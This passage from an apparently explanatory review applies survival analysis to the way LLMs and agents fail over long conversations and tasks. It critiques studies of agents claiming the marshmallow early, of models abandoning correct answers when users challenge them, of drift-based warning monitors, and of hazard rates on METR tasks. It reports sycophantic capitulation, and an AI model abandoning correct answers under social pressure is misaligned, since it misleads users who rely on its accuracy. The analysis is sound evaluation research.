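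In ordinary transcripts, turns and tokens rise together, so a regression that includes both can't easily separate their effects. An experiment can separate them better by fixing the total amount of work and varying the number of turns. Sinha and colleagues did this with the addition task and found no general rule. Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many easy turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with a moderate number of moderately hard turns. For a chatbot, a researcher could randomly assign conversations to short or long replies and compare the failure curves at the same turn and at the same token count.

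A model usually gets no information about whether 20 turns took ten minutes or a week, unless the user mentions it or the software adds timestamps. Elapsed time can still matter because the user may grow tired or more distressed during a long session, which is the kind of length OpenAI's reminders to take a break are meant to address. But minutes are a poor basis for comparing models. If a faster server delivers the same replies in half the time, the time to failure in minutes also falls, even though the model is no less safe.

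## Which conversations fail early, and can failure be predicted?

A failure curve averages over conversations with very different risks. If a developer could recognize the risky ones from the initial instructions or from the user's messages along the way, they could trigger a safeguard before the conversation fails. Two studies already mentioned looked for such signs. One varied the instructions given to agents in the marshmallow game, and the other tracked how much the meaning of a user's messages changed while the user challenged a correct answer.

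### Three patterns in the marshmallow game

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports that 17.6% of runs ended with an early claim, in which the agent took one marshmallow instead of waiting 20 steps for two. That figure averages the rates for 512 combinations of model and settings. Of all 84,540 runs, 14,025 (16.6%) ended with an early claim.

About a third of the claims came at the first step, when 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow. Over the other 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7%. The eight models behaved quite differently, and the researchers describe three patterns: a hazard that stays low throughout, an early spike, and an early spike followed by a second rise in the last six steps.

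| Model | Hazard over the 20 steps | Early claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Low throughout | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Low throughout | 267 |
| Qwen3-235B | Low throughout, or early spike | 934 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Early spike | 1,363 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Early spike | 3,350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Early spike | 4,545 |
| Devstral Small | Early spike and late rise | 1,183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early spike and late rise | 2,123 |

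The counts leave out 245 claims whose stated reasons the researchers couldn't classify. Gemini and DeepSeek made 57% of the remaining claims, so the pooled curve mostly describes those two models. A ten-step test would have missed the late rise in Devstral and Llama.

The grouping is loose. The researchers list Qwen3-235B among the low-risk models in one place and use it as an example of an early spike in another. They also put DeepSeek in a separate "context-sensitive" group in one table. GPT-4o-mini's 15 claims are too few to show a pattern. The table is useful evidence that patterns differ between models, but not a guide to which pattern a current model would follow.

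### A median that can't be a median

The study also gives a median time to claim of about 17 steps. The median of a survival curve is the step by which half of all runs have failed. Here 82% of runs never failed, so the curve has no median within the 20 steps.

The researchers describe 17 steps as the median wait among agents that claimed, but that doesn't fit their other figures. Agents waited 16.47 steps on average across all runs. If agents that never claimed are counted as waiting 19 steps, the highest step number when steps start at 0, then those that claimed must have waited fewer than five steps on average. A median of 17 would make that average at least 8.5.

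The unrounded value is 16.98, so it is probably an average of the medians in the 512 combinations, with every agent that held out recorded at the limit. If 89% of the combinations had a median of 19 and the rest had a median of 1, the average would be about 17. Most agents never give in, and many of the others do so at the first step, but a reader who took the figure at face value would think that agents typically give in near the end.

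### Is taking the marshmallow misbehaviour?

The personas assigned to the agents mattered far more than anything else the researchers varied. Compared with agents told to play an adult, the odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child and 5.60 times as high for those playing a senior. Agents told that they craved marshmallows had 3.8 times the odds of agents told that they felt neutral about them. The regression multiplies these effects, which implies that an agent playing a child who craves marshmallows has about 33 times the odds of one playing an adult who feels neutral about them.

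Other settings had little effect. Requiring agents to question themselves before acting raised the odds by 10%, and letting them see what other agents did had no detectable effect.

With the personas removed, nearly every agent waited to the end, so the failures came mostly from the personas. A model told to play a hungry child is arguably following instructions when it eats the marshmallow. The rules also allow the agent to eat the marshmallow at any time, so eating it early earns a smaller reward but doesn't break a rule.

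The real failure that the game most resembles may be an agent settling for a quick partial result when the user wanted the whole job done. The game doesn't resemble an agent doing something the user has forbidden. A closer test of that would drop the personas, forbid the early claim and give the agent some reason to make it anyway. The researchers call the game a stress test and warn that it can't substitute for real deployment.

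### What agents write before they give in

Each agent that claimed early also wrote down its reasoning. In the first six steps, 42.6% of these texts cited an impulse or craving. In the last six, 16.0% did, while 19.7% cited fatigue. The researchers suspect that models have learned how people write about self-control, or that a long wait makes fatigue a more natural excuse. They don't think the models were getting tired.

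The reasons agents give for claiming can also be wrong about the cause. Of the agents that claimed and could see others playing, 5% cited the others' behaviour, but seeing others didn't change how often agents claimed.

Contradictions were more common in texts with more words such as "because", "if" and "but". The rate rose from 0.43% in the quarter of texts with the fewest such words to 1.89% in the quarter with the most. The researchers conclude that elaborate reasoning isn't a sign of reliability. But the correlation is only 0.04, and all the texts come from agents that gave in. To test whether contradictions predict failure, a researcher would need to compare these texts with texts written at the same step by agents that went on to wait.

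### Challenges to a correct answer

Li and colleagues looked for warning signs in the user's messages instead. Their *Time-to-Inconsistency* study covers 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. Each conversation starts with a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly. The user then challenges the answer up to eight times, and the conversation counts as failed at the model's first wrong answer.

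The questions and challenges come from a benchmark in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark uses eight fixed messages, the mildest of which is "Are you sure?" Others insult the model, claim expertise or say that most people disagree. Two of the eight name a specific wrong answer, and one of those pretends to agree with the model.

That earlier paper tested six models both with a user who repeated one challenge and with a user who sent all eight in random order. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the challenge was repeated, but it dropped sharply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max when the challenges varied. Llama 3.3 70B was especially likely to give in to a user who claimed to be an expert.

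A model's initial accuracy was a poor guide to how long it would keep its answer. Claude's first answer was right 85% of the time and GPT-4o's 78%, but Claude's answers first changed between right and wrong at round 4.38 on average, compared with 6.84 for GPT-4o. These averages depend on the score given to conversations with no change, which is 9 in the formula in *Firm or Fickle?* but −1 in the accompanying text. A score of −1 would make perfect steadiness the worst possible result, and GPT-4o's high average suggests that the researchers used 9.

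### Three measures of semantic drift

Li and colleagues summarize the user's messages by their semantic drift, which is how much their meaning changes. A separate language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 for identical messages and tends to be larger for messages with less in common.

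If e(t) is the embedding of the user's message at turn t and c(t) is the embedding of the whole conversation up to and including turn t, the three measures are:

- Prompt-to-prompt drift, the distance between the user's last two messages: 1 − cos(e(t−1), e(t))
- Context-to-prompt drift, the distance between the conversation so far and the new message: 1 − cos(c(t−1), e(t))
- Cumulative drift, the sum of all prompt-to-prompt drift from turn 2 to turn t

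In Li and colleagues' Cox model, a large jump between two messages was associated with a higher risk of failure, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 to 4.6 for GPT-4o. The ratios for context-to-prompt drift were between 1.1 and 3.1. Those for cumulative drift were between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, so conversations with more accumulated change were less likely to fail at the next turn. Li and colleagues call this effect protective and suggest that a model that has been through several shifts without failing adapts to them.

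### Does accumulated drift protect?

The measures overlap because each new jump also adds to the cumulative total. If both ratios are per unit of drift, a one-unit jump multiplies the hazard by both. For Gemini, the product is at most 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), so a jump would lower the risk at least slightly, even though its own ratio is above 1. For GPT-4o, the product could be from 0.9 to 3.7. Both ratios are therefore needed to judge whether jumps are dangerous or accumulated drift is protective.

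A bigger problem is that the eight challenges are scripted. Because their wording is fixed, the distance between any two of them is nearly fixed too, so drift mostly reflects which challenge followed which. A jump may appear to raise the risk of failure because the new message names a wrong answer, and the same message might be just as risky without the jump. Gupta and colleagues found that naming a wrong answer had a large effect in their audit of another benchmark.

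Selection can make past drift look protective even if the drift does nothing for the model, because the conversations most likely to fail have already dropped out. Imagine 100 conversations, 50 about questions where the model never gives in and 50 about questions where it is shaky. If the first challenge is mild, 10% of the shaky conversations fail, and 45 of the remaining 95 are shaky. If the first challenge is a sharp change of approach, 50% of the shaky conversations fail, and only 25 of the remaining 75 are shaky.

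Both groups then receive the same second challenge, which causes 20% of shaky conversations to fail. The hazard is 9.5% in the group that had the mild challenge and 6.7% in the group that had the sharp one, a hazard ratio of 0.70. This ratio is within the range Li and colleagues found, even though no model in this example has adapted to anything.

The order of the challenges could have a similar effect. If each challenge appears only once, a conversation that has survived the most dangerous one won't face it again. If that challenge is also far in meaning from the others, high cumulative drift would partly indicate that the conversation had already survived it.

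Another possible problem is that the accelerated-failure-time models use drift totals for the whole conversation. If the sums stop at the first failure, a conversation has a larger total simply by lasting longer, so using the total to predict time to failure repeats the mistake of the Academy Award study.

Neither the main text nor the appendices say whether the sums stop at failure. The conversations themselves probably continued after a failure. Nine models and 700 questions give at most 6,300 conversations, and 36,951 turns is about what 73% of those would produce if they all ran for eight rounds. The average first-answer accuracy in *Firm or Fickle?* was also 73%. The sums may still stop at failure. If they don't, the totals include user messages sent after the failure, which can't have caused it.

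Li and colleagues describe their high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. Its median survival was 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. On that description, high cumulative drift goes with early failure, which conflicts with the idea that it is protective. It also conflicts with the pattern expected if drift were summed only until failure, since conversations that failed early would then tend to have smaller totals.

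A mislabelled group may be the explanation. The high-risk median ranges from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds across the fitted models, but it would be the same for every model if the researchers had divided the conversations by drift alone. They probably divided them by each model's predicted risk. If so, the groups are evidence that the predictions contain some information, but not evidence about drift in particular.

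If the conversations used the varied challenges in random order, as the description suggests, researchers could settle much of this with the existing transcripts. They could take all conversations in which the same challenge arrived at round 5 and compare them by what came at round 4. Even more simply, they could add the type of challenge to the regression. If the effect of drift then disappeared, it was due to the scripted challenges rather than to drift itself.

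### How accurate were the predictions?

Li and colleagues compared Cox and accelerated-failure-time models with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees and needs no fixed formula for the hazard. They measured accuracy in two ways. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the model correctly picks the one that fails first, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, and lower is better. These are the main results on held-out conversations:

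| Fitted model | Concordance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with a separate drift effect for each language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull, with a separate drift effect for each language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Log-normal | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All the models ranked conversations about equally well, but the Weibull model's Brier score, which measures error, was 48% lower than the Cox model's. Giving every conversation a 50% chance of surviving always produces a Brier score of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The Cox models did worse than that from round 3 on, so something was wrong with their probabilities, and the Weibull model's improvement over them isn't impressive.

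Li and colleagues attribute the Cox models' weakness to the effect of drift changing over the conversation. That can't explain the Weibull model's advantage, because it also assumes proportional hazards. A more likely reason is that the Cox models used drift at each turn, while the accelerated-failure-time models, including the Weibull, used summaries of the whole conversation. An error in how the researchers converted the Cox results into probabilities could also be responsible.

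The accelerated-failure-time models weren't much better than the 50% rule in the middle of the conversation either. At round 4 the Weibull model scored 0.267, the log-normal model 0.265 and the forest 0.262. Their good averages come from the early and late rounds, and the last round is suspicious:

| Fitted model | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.366 | 0.432 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
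| Weibull | 0.267 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal | 0.265 | 0.209 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| Random survival forest | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.084 |

A score of 0.000 at round 8 would mean that the log-normal model assigned a probability of at least 98% to the actual outcome of nearly every conversation. Elsewhere in the study, 52 of 140 conversations survive all eight rounds, so the model would have had to separate these from the rest almost perfectly, which it did not come close to doing at round 7.

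The way the researchers scored the survivors could produce such a result. A conversation that reaches the limit has a recorded time of 8, the same as one that fails at round 8. If the scoring counts only conversations with a recorded time greater than 8 as survivors, there are none, and a model that predicts no survivors gets a perfect score. Leaving the survivors out would have the same effect, because every remaining conversation has failed. Li and colleagues don't describe how they scored these conversations. Leaving out round 8 would raise the log-normal model's average from 0.180 to about 0.206.

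### A warning two turns ahead

Li and colleagues also turned a small accelerated-failure-time model into a monitor that issues an alert when the predicted risk over the next two turns is high. The risk is

1 − S(t+2)/S(t)

S(t) here is the predicted chance that this particular conversation is still intact after turn t. For example, if S(3) is 0.80 and S(5) is 0.60, and the conversation is intact after turn 3, its predicted risk of failing by the end of turn 5 is 25% (1 − 0.60/0.80). A developer could respond to an alert by having a second model check the next answer or by reminding the model of its original reasoning.

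The researchers compared the monitor with a simpler rule that issues an alert when drift passes a threshold:

| Rule | Alerts among the 88 conversations that failed | Alerts among the 52 that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk over two turns | 76% | 19% |
| Drift threshold | 62% | 32% |

The monitor did better on both measures, but the sample is small, and 10 false alerts among 52 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 32%. The size of the test set is also puzzling. Li and colleagues write that they held out a fifth of the conversations, which should be more than 800, whereas a fifth of the 700 questions is 140.

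In this test, where 63% of the conversations failed, 87% of the alerts were right. Failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. If 20 of every 1,000 conversations failed, and the monitor flagged the same shares of failed and successful conversations as in the test, it would catch about 15 of the failures and raise about 190 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alerts would then be right. That might be acceptable if an alert triggers an automatic check that takes little compute, but not if a person has to respond.

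The monitor has been tried only on recorded conversations. A live monitor would have access only to the messages sent so far, so a fair test has to recompute every drift total at each turn and make some assumption about the next two messages. Live users also won't always follow the script. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" and then moves on to a dinner recipe produces a large jump in meaning without putting any pressure on the model. And once an alert changes what the model does next, the recorded conversations no longer show what would have happened.

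### Other signals

The model's own confidence may be a more direct signal than the user's wording. *Firm or Fickle?* estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, and found that confidence and accuracy fell in the same rounds. When each answer's confidence score was added to the conversation, average accuracy under challenge rose from 71.3% to 74.8%. With the scores included, accuracy fell only from 75.4% in the first round to 74.1% in the eighth.

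Those are averages for each round, so they don't show that the conversations with low confidence were the ones that failed. A researcher could easily check this by recording the confidence of each correct first answer, before any challenge, and plotting separate survival curves for the high and low scores.

Failure can also be predicted from the prompt alone. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use survival analysis to predict how many responses a model generates before one is unsafe. They measure time in generated responses, not conversation turns. They chose survival methods because unsafe responses are often too rare to observe directly. For example, if one response in 10,000 to a given prompt is unsafe, a tester who generates 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure and would have to treat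 the prompt as censored.

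## Does an agent's risk per step rise, fall or stay constant?

After an hour of work without failure, an agent's chance of failing in the next minute may be the same as it was in the first minute, or it may be higher or lower. Anyone predicting how the agent will do on tasks longer than those in the test has to assume one of the three. Researchers have published evidence for each, mostly about agents failing to finish their work rather than doing something forbidden.

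### METR's time horizon as a survival curve

Much of the argument concerns data from METR, a research non-profit that tests agents on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at such a number. The suite has 228 tasks. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and relied on an expert's value instead. It then runs each agent on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

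p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T)^b]

Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, T is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

METR's curve resembles a survival curve with human minutes in place of turns, but METR estimates it only from whether each run succeeded, not from when it went wrong, and the ten-minute tasks are different from the two-hour ones. It is like a chatbot survival curve estimated from pass rates at several turn limits, with a new set of scenarios for each limit. To interpret METR's curve as risk building up during a run, a researcher has to assume that the first ten minutes of a two-hour task are as risky as a ten-minute task.

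### The case for a constant hazard

Ord based the idea that agents have a half-life on METR's data. With a constant hazard, success halves each time the task gets longer by one half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

The half-life T is then the same thing as the 50% time horizon, and it determines every other horizon. The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 80% this is 0.322 × T, or about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

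A constant hazard is plausible because a long task is often a chain of smaller ones. If the agent has to succeed at all of them, its chances of success on each one multiply, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks. The constant-hazard curve is also simpler, with one adjustable number to METR's two. Ord judged by eye that the simpler curve matched the published graphs about as well, and called for a formal comparison.

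*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later compared the same two kinds of curve on mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. The constant hazard therefore did no worse there, but when two curves fit equally well, we can't tell from the data which is right.

Ord also points out that a constant hazard would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days. This is weak evidence for a constant hazard, because the two horizons would grow at the same pace under any curve that keeps its shape while its time scale stretches.

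Humans didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern even in 2025. They completed about half of the tasks that lasted 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that lasted 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%. The gap between human performance and a constant hazard is therefore much larger than Ord reported.

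### The case for a falling hazard

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which Li and colleagues had used for conversations:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who notes that a better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the same curve without it. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

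The change makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a large one far from it. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Shape k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.5 minutes | 77 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (most agents) | 12 seconds | 36 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.15 seconds | 11 minutes | 31% |

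The 99% column is unreliable because it comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the lengths it was fitted to, and METR's own curve would give quite different values. According to Ord, the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the value from METR's curve, although METR's curve fits the data only slightly better.

Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord because it had a long 50% horizon but only an average one at 80%. A lower k, closer to that of humans, would explain this perfectly, but the model's fitted k was about the same as for other agents. Ord suspects that the data for any individual model are too noisy to say more.

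METR's curve also implies a continuously falling hazard when b is 1 or less, so the pooled hazard per human minute probably falls for many agents. It's much less clear that any agent becomes less likely to fail at each step as it works.

### Two arguments for a rising hazard

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models synthetic tasks made up of dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date through a series of operations. In the long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises.

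These are per-turn rates, not hazards. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover after an error, so accuracy can fall even if the hazard doesn't rise. Suppose three-eighths of 30-step runs go wrong at the first step, the rest have a 1.4% chance of going wrong at every step, and none recover. Accuracy then averages 58% in the first third and 44% in the last, as Mittal found. Mittal has released the raw runs, so anyone could calculate the actual hazard at each step.

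Most of Mittal's other results favour a constant hazard. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with the number of steps roughly as a constant hazard predicts. In the other eight, success was near-perfect up to some number of steps and then collapsed, as it would if the hazard rose sharply.

The sharpest drop in success is on a task where the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of every 4-link chain, 87% of the 8-link chains and 13% of the 16-link chains. If those are points on one survival curve, the hazard was about 3% per link from links 5 to 8 and about 21% from links 9 to 16. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3's hazard stayed near 10%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 33% to 12%. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs. Qwen2.5-7B finished more of the 16-link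 chains (33%) than the 4-link chains (7%), but a survival curve can't rise. I don't expect any of these patterns to carry over to the leading systems of late 2026, because all nine models tested are small or old.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant hazard would predict. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four groups: short (up to 5 minutes of human time), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (over 120). To test for a constant hazard, they treated medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, for the long ones, but it completed only 22.2%.

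Qwen3 30B is an exception, though. By the same rule, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Mistral 24B completed 62.6% of them, compared with a predicted 29.5%. Khanal and colleagues' case is stronger on medium tasks, where six of the ten models did worse than predicted. But the result depends on the assumed lengths. Treating long tasks as four times the length of short ones roughly fits the step counts in their software examples, but measured by the time humans need, every long task is at least six times the length of any short one. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than predicted on long tasks.

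The four groups contain different tasks, so they don't form one survival curve. Average success rose slightly, from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Some document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed acceleration to correlated errors. They argue that an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more, so faultless runs become rarer than they would be with independent errors. But if the error rate per step is fixed, correlation normally makes faultless runs more common, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. For example, if two steps each fail 10% of the time, 81% of runs are faultless when errors are independent and 90% when they always occur together. Over ten steps, the figures are 35% and 90%.

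The appendix to *Beyond pass@1* gives an upper limit on the share of faultless runs, and this limit falls as the correlation increases. For the two steps that always fail together, the limit is 75%, but the true share is 90%, so the formula must be wrong.

Mistakes could also be correlated because a first mistake makes later ones more likely, as in the experiments with planted errors. That wouldn't change the share of faultless runs, which depends only on what happens before the first mistake.

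Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. They see this as a sign of correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that the very long tasks were harder from the start. If so, the difference doesn't show whether risk grows during a run.

### How compounding mistakes could raise the hazard

A rising hazard is still plausible when a run can survive its first mistake. For example, an agent might have a constant 10% chance of a mistake at each step and fail at its second mistake. It can't fail at step 1, and its hazard rises from 1% at step 2 to 5% at step 10 because more of the surviving runs already contain one mistake.

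Whether risk per step appears to rise or fall depends on which moment counts as the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and identify when the original fault and the visible symptom occurred. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. Failures would therefore cluster near the start if dated by fault and near the end if dated by symptom.

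Part of that gap comes from the definition, since Wang and colleagues date the symptom to the final failing output or the end of the run. These figures also include only failed runs, so nobody can calculate a hazard from them.

### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

The case for a falling hazard has a different weakness, which is heterogeneity. Take 100 conversations, half with a 20% hazard at every turn and half with a 1% hazard. No conversation's risk ever changes, but the pooled hazard falls:

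| Turn | Risky conversations left | Steady conversations left | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 20.5 | 48 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 45.7 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 41.3 | 1.3% |

The risky conversations fail early, so the average increasingly reflects the less risky ones that remain. A researcher who saw only the last column might mistakenly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as a conversation goes on.

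A mixture can even hide a rising hazard. If both hazards grow by a twentieth of their value each turn, they reach 31% and 1.6% by turn 10, yet the pooled hazard still falls from 10.5% to 3.9%. A fixed mixture of constant hazards, however, never produces a rising pooled hazard. A rising pooled hazard is therefore better evidence about individual runs than a falling one, provided the mix of tasks doesn't change with length.

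Mittal's projections seem to contain this effect. The average reliability per step was 0.61, and Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But a reliability of 0.61 at every step would give only 2% success at 8 steps (0.61^8). Mittal probably made a projection for each pair of model and task and then averaged them. Pairs with near-perfect reliability would account for most of the projected success at 100 steps, because nearly all the others would have failed. The projected averages imply a hazard of about 10% per step over the first 8 steps and 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100, even though the method assumes constant hazards.

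Ord had raised the same possibility for METR's data in a footnote in 2025. Some tasks may be easier per minute than others, so an agent could have a constant hazard on every task and still appear to have a falling one overall. One version of this reproduces METR's curve exactly. Let each task have its own constant hazard r, and let r follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T across tasks. The average of exp(−rt) over all tasks is then

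1 / (1 + t/T)

which is METR's curve with b = 1. Its hazard falls by half between the start and the 50% horizon, though the agent never gets any safer on any task.

METR's tasks do seem to vary in this way, because the time a task takes a human is a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, success barely drops as tasks get longer. This would appear as a low hazard on a survival curve, but it would result from the choice of tasks rather than from how the agent changes during a run.

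### What repeated runs add

Zhao's single-author preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) examines what METR's data can show. For its first result, it assumes that the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k and that tasks differ in overall risk. METR's curve with steepness b can then arise from any k equal to or greater than b. If b is 0.8, for example, k could be 0.8, 1 or 2, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. All three produce the same curve, so testing more tasks wouldn't distinguish them.

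The same holds for Hamilton's fits. A pooled k of 0.6 shows only that the k within tasks is at least 0.6.

Running each task twice is a way to test whether the hazard is constant within tasks. If an agent's chance of completing a task is p, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is p². With a constant hazard, the chance of completing a task twice as long is also p². This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average. If the hazard is constant within tasks, the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single run succeeds.

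With a rising hazard, doubling the length more than doubles the total risk, so two short runs are safer than one run of twice the length. With a falling hazard, they are riskier. In Zhao's model, the success rate for two runs of length t matches the single-run rate at length

2^(1/k) × t

That is 2t for a constant hazard, 1.4t for k = 2 and 4t for k = 0.5. These are the predictions at the 50% horizon when b is 0.8:

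| Risk within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

High agreement between runs of the same task means that tasks differ a lot, with some almost always solved and others almost never. On their own, differences this large would make the pooled hazard fall steeply. If it falls only gently, the hazard within individual tasks must be rising and partly offsetting the fall.

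Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao estimated 1/k separately for each model. A value below 1 means a rising hazard. The table counts the frontier models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose whole 95% confidence interval for 1/k was below 1. TH1.0 and TH1.1 are METR's two public data releases.

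| Runs and tasks compared | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with human timings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The middle row matters because runs launched together may fail together from a shared problem, such as a server fault, which would look like evidence for a rising hazard. Using runs from different batches avoids this error, but only five frontier models in TH1.1 had enough such runs.

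No interval in the main analyses was entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. The intervals entirely below 1 are evidence against an average hazard (the total risk so far divided by the time so far) that stays level or falls as a task goes on, but they don't show that the hazard itself rises at every moment.

The bottom row is a serious reason for doubt. When Zhao removed the tasks whose human times were estimates, no frontier model in TH1.1 gave a clear result. Fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates of 1/k also changed. Across all eligible TH1.1 models, including weaker ones, the median 1/k rose from 0.66 to 0.78. With only the tasks whose times were estimated, it was 0.98. So part of the apparent rise in risk per step may come from combining two kinds of task. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but can't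 tell which is right.

Some of the estimates are also implausibly steep. The estimate of 1/k for GPT-5 in TH1.0, using different batches, is 0.30. If that were right, GPT-5's risk per minute would grow almost fivefold each time its progress through a task doubled. It seems more likely that longer tasks are disproportionately harder for agents than that any agent deteriorates so fast.

Zhao's conclusion rests on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

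- Repeated runs of a task are independent, or at least those in different batches are.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's curve has the right shape.
- The choice of which tasks to rerun didn't distort the comparison.
- A short task behaves like the beginning of a long one.

Without the last assumption, a k above 1 could mean that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Zhao says the data are consistent with both explanations. The intervals also have no correction for testing many models. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The newest models in the analysis, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, predate the leading systems of late 2026.

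### An experiment that would decide

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. They could take 100 tasks that each take a person four hours and define checkpoints after one, two and four hours of human work, each with its own automatic test. On each run, the agent would start from scratch and work to one of the three checkpoints, with ten runs per checkpoint.

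If an agent reaches a task's first checkpoint, at one hour, 80% of the time, a constant hazard predicts 64% success at two hours and 41% at four. Lower success than predicted would mean the hazard rises, and higher success would mean it falls. Differences between tasks can't create a false trend because each comparison is within one task.

Ten runs are too few to judge a single task, but researchers can average over all 100 tasks. They would compare how often two one-hour runs of a task both succeed with how often one two-hour run succeeds. If both one-hour runs succeed 40% of the time, a 40% success rate on two-hour runs would suggest a constant hazard on average, and 30% would suggest a rising one. An experiment of this size could reliably detect a gap of roughly seven percentage points. Zhao makes the same comparison, but here the one-hour task is the beginning of the two-hour task, and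 the result doesn't depend on the shape of METR's curve.

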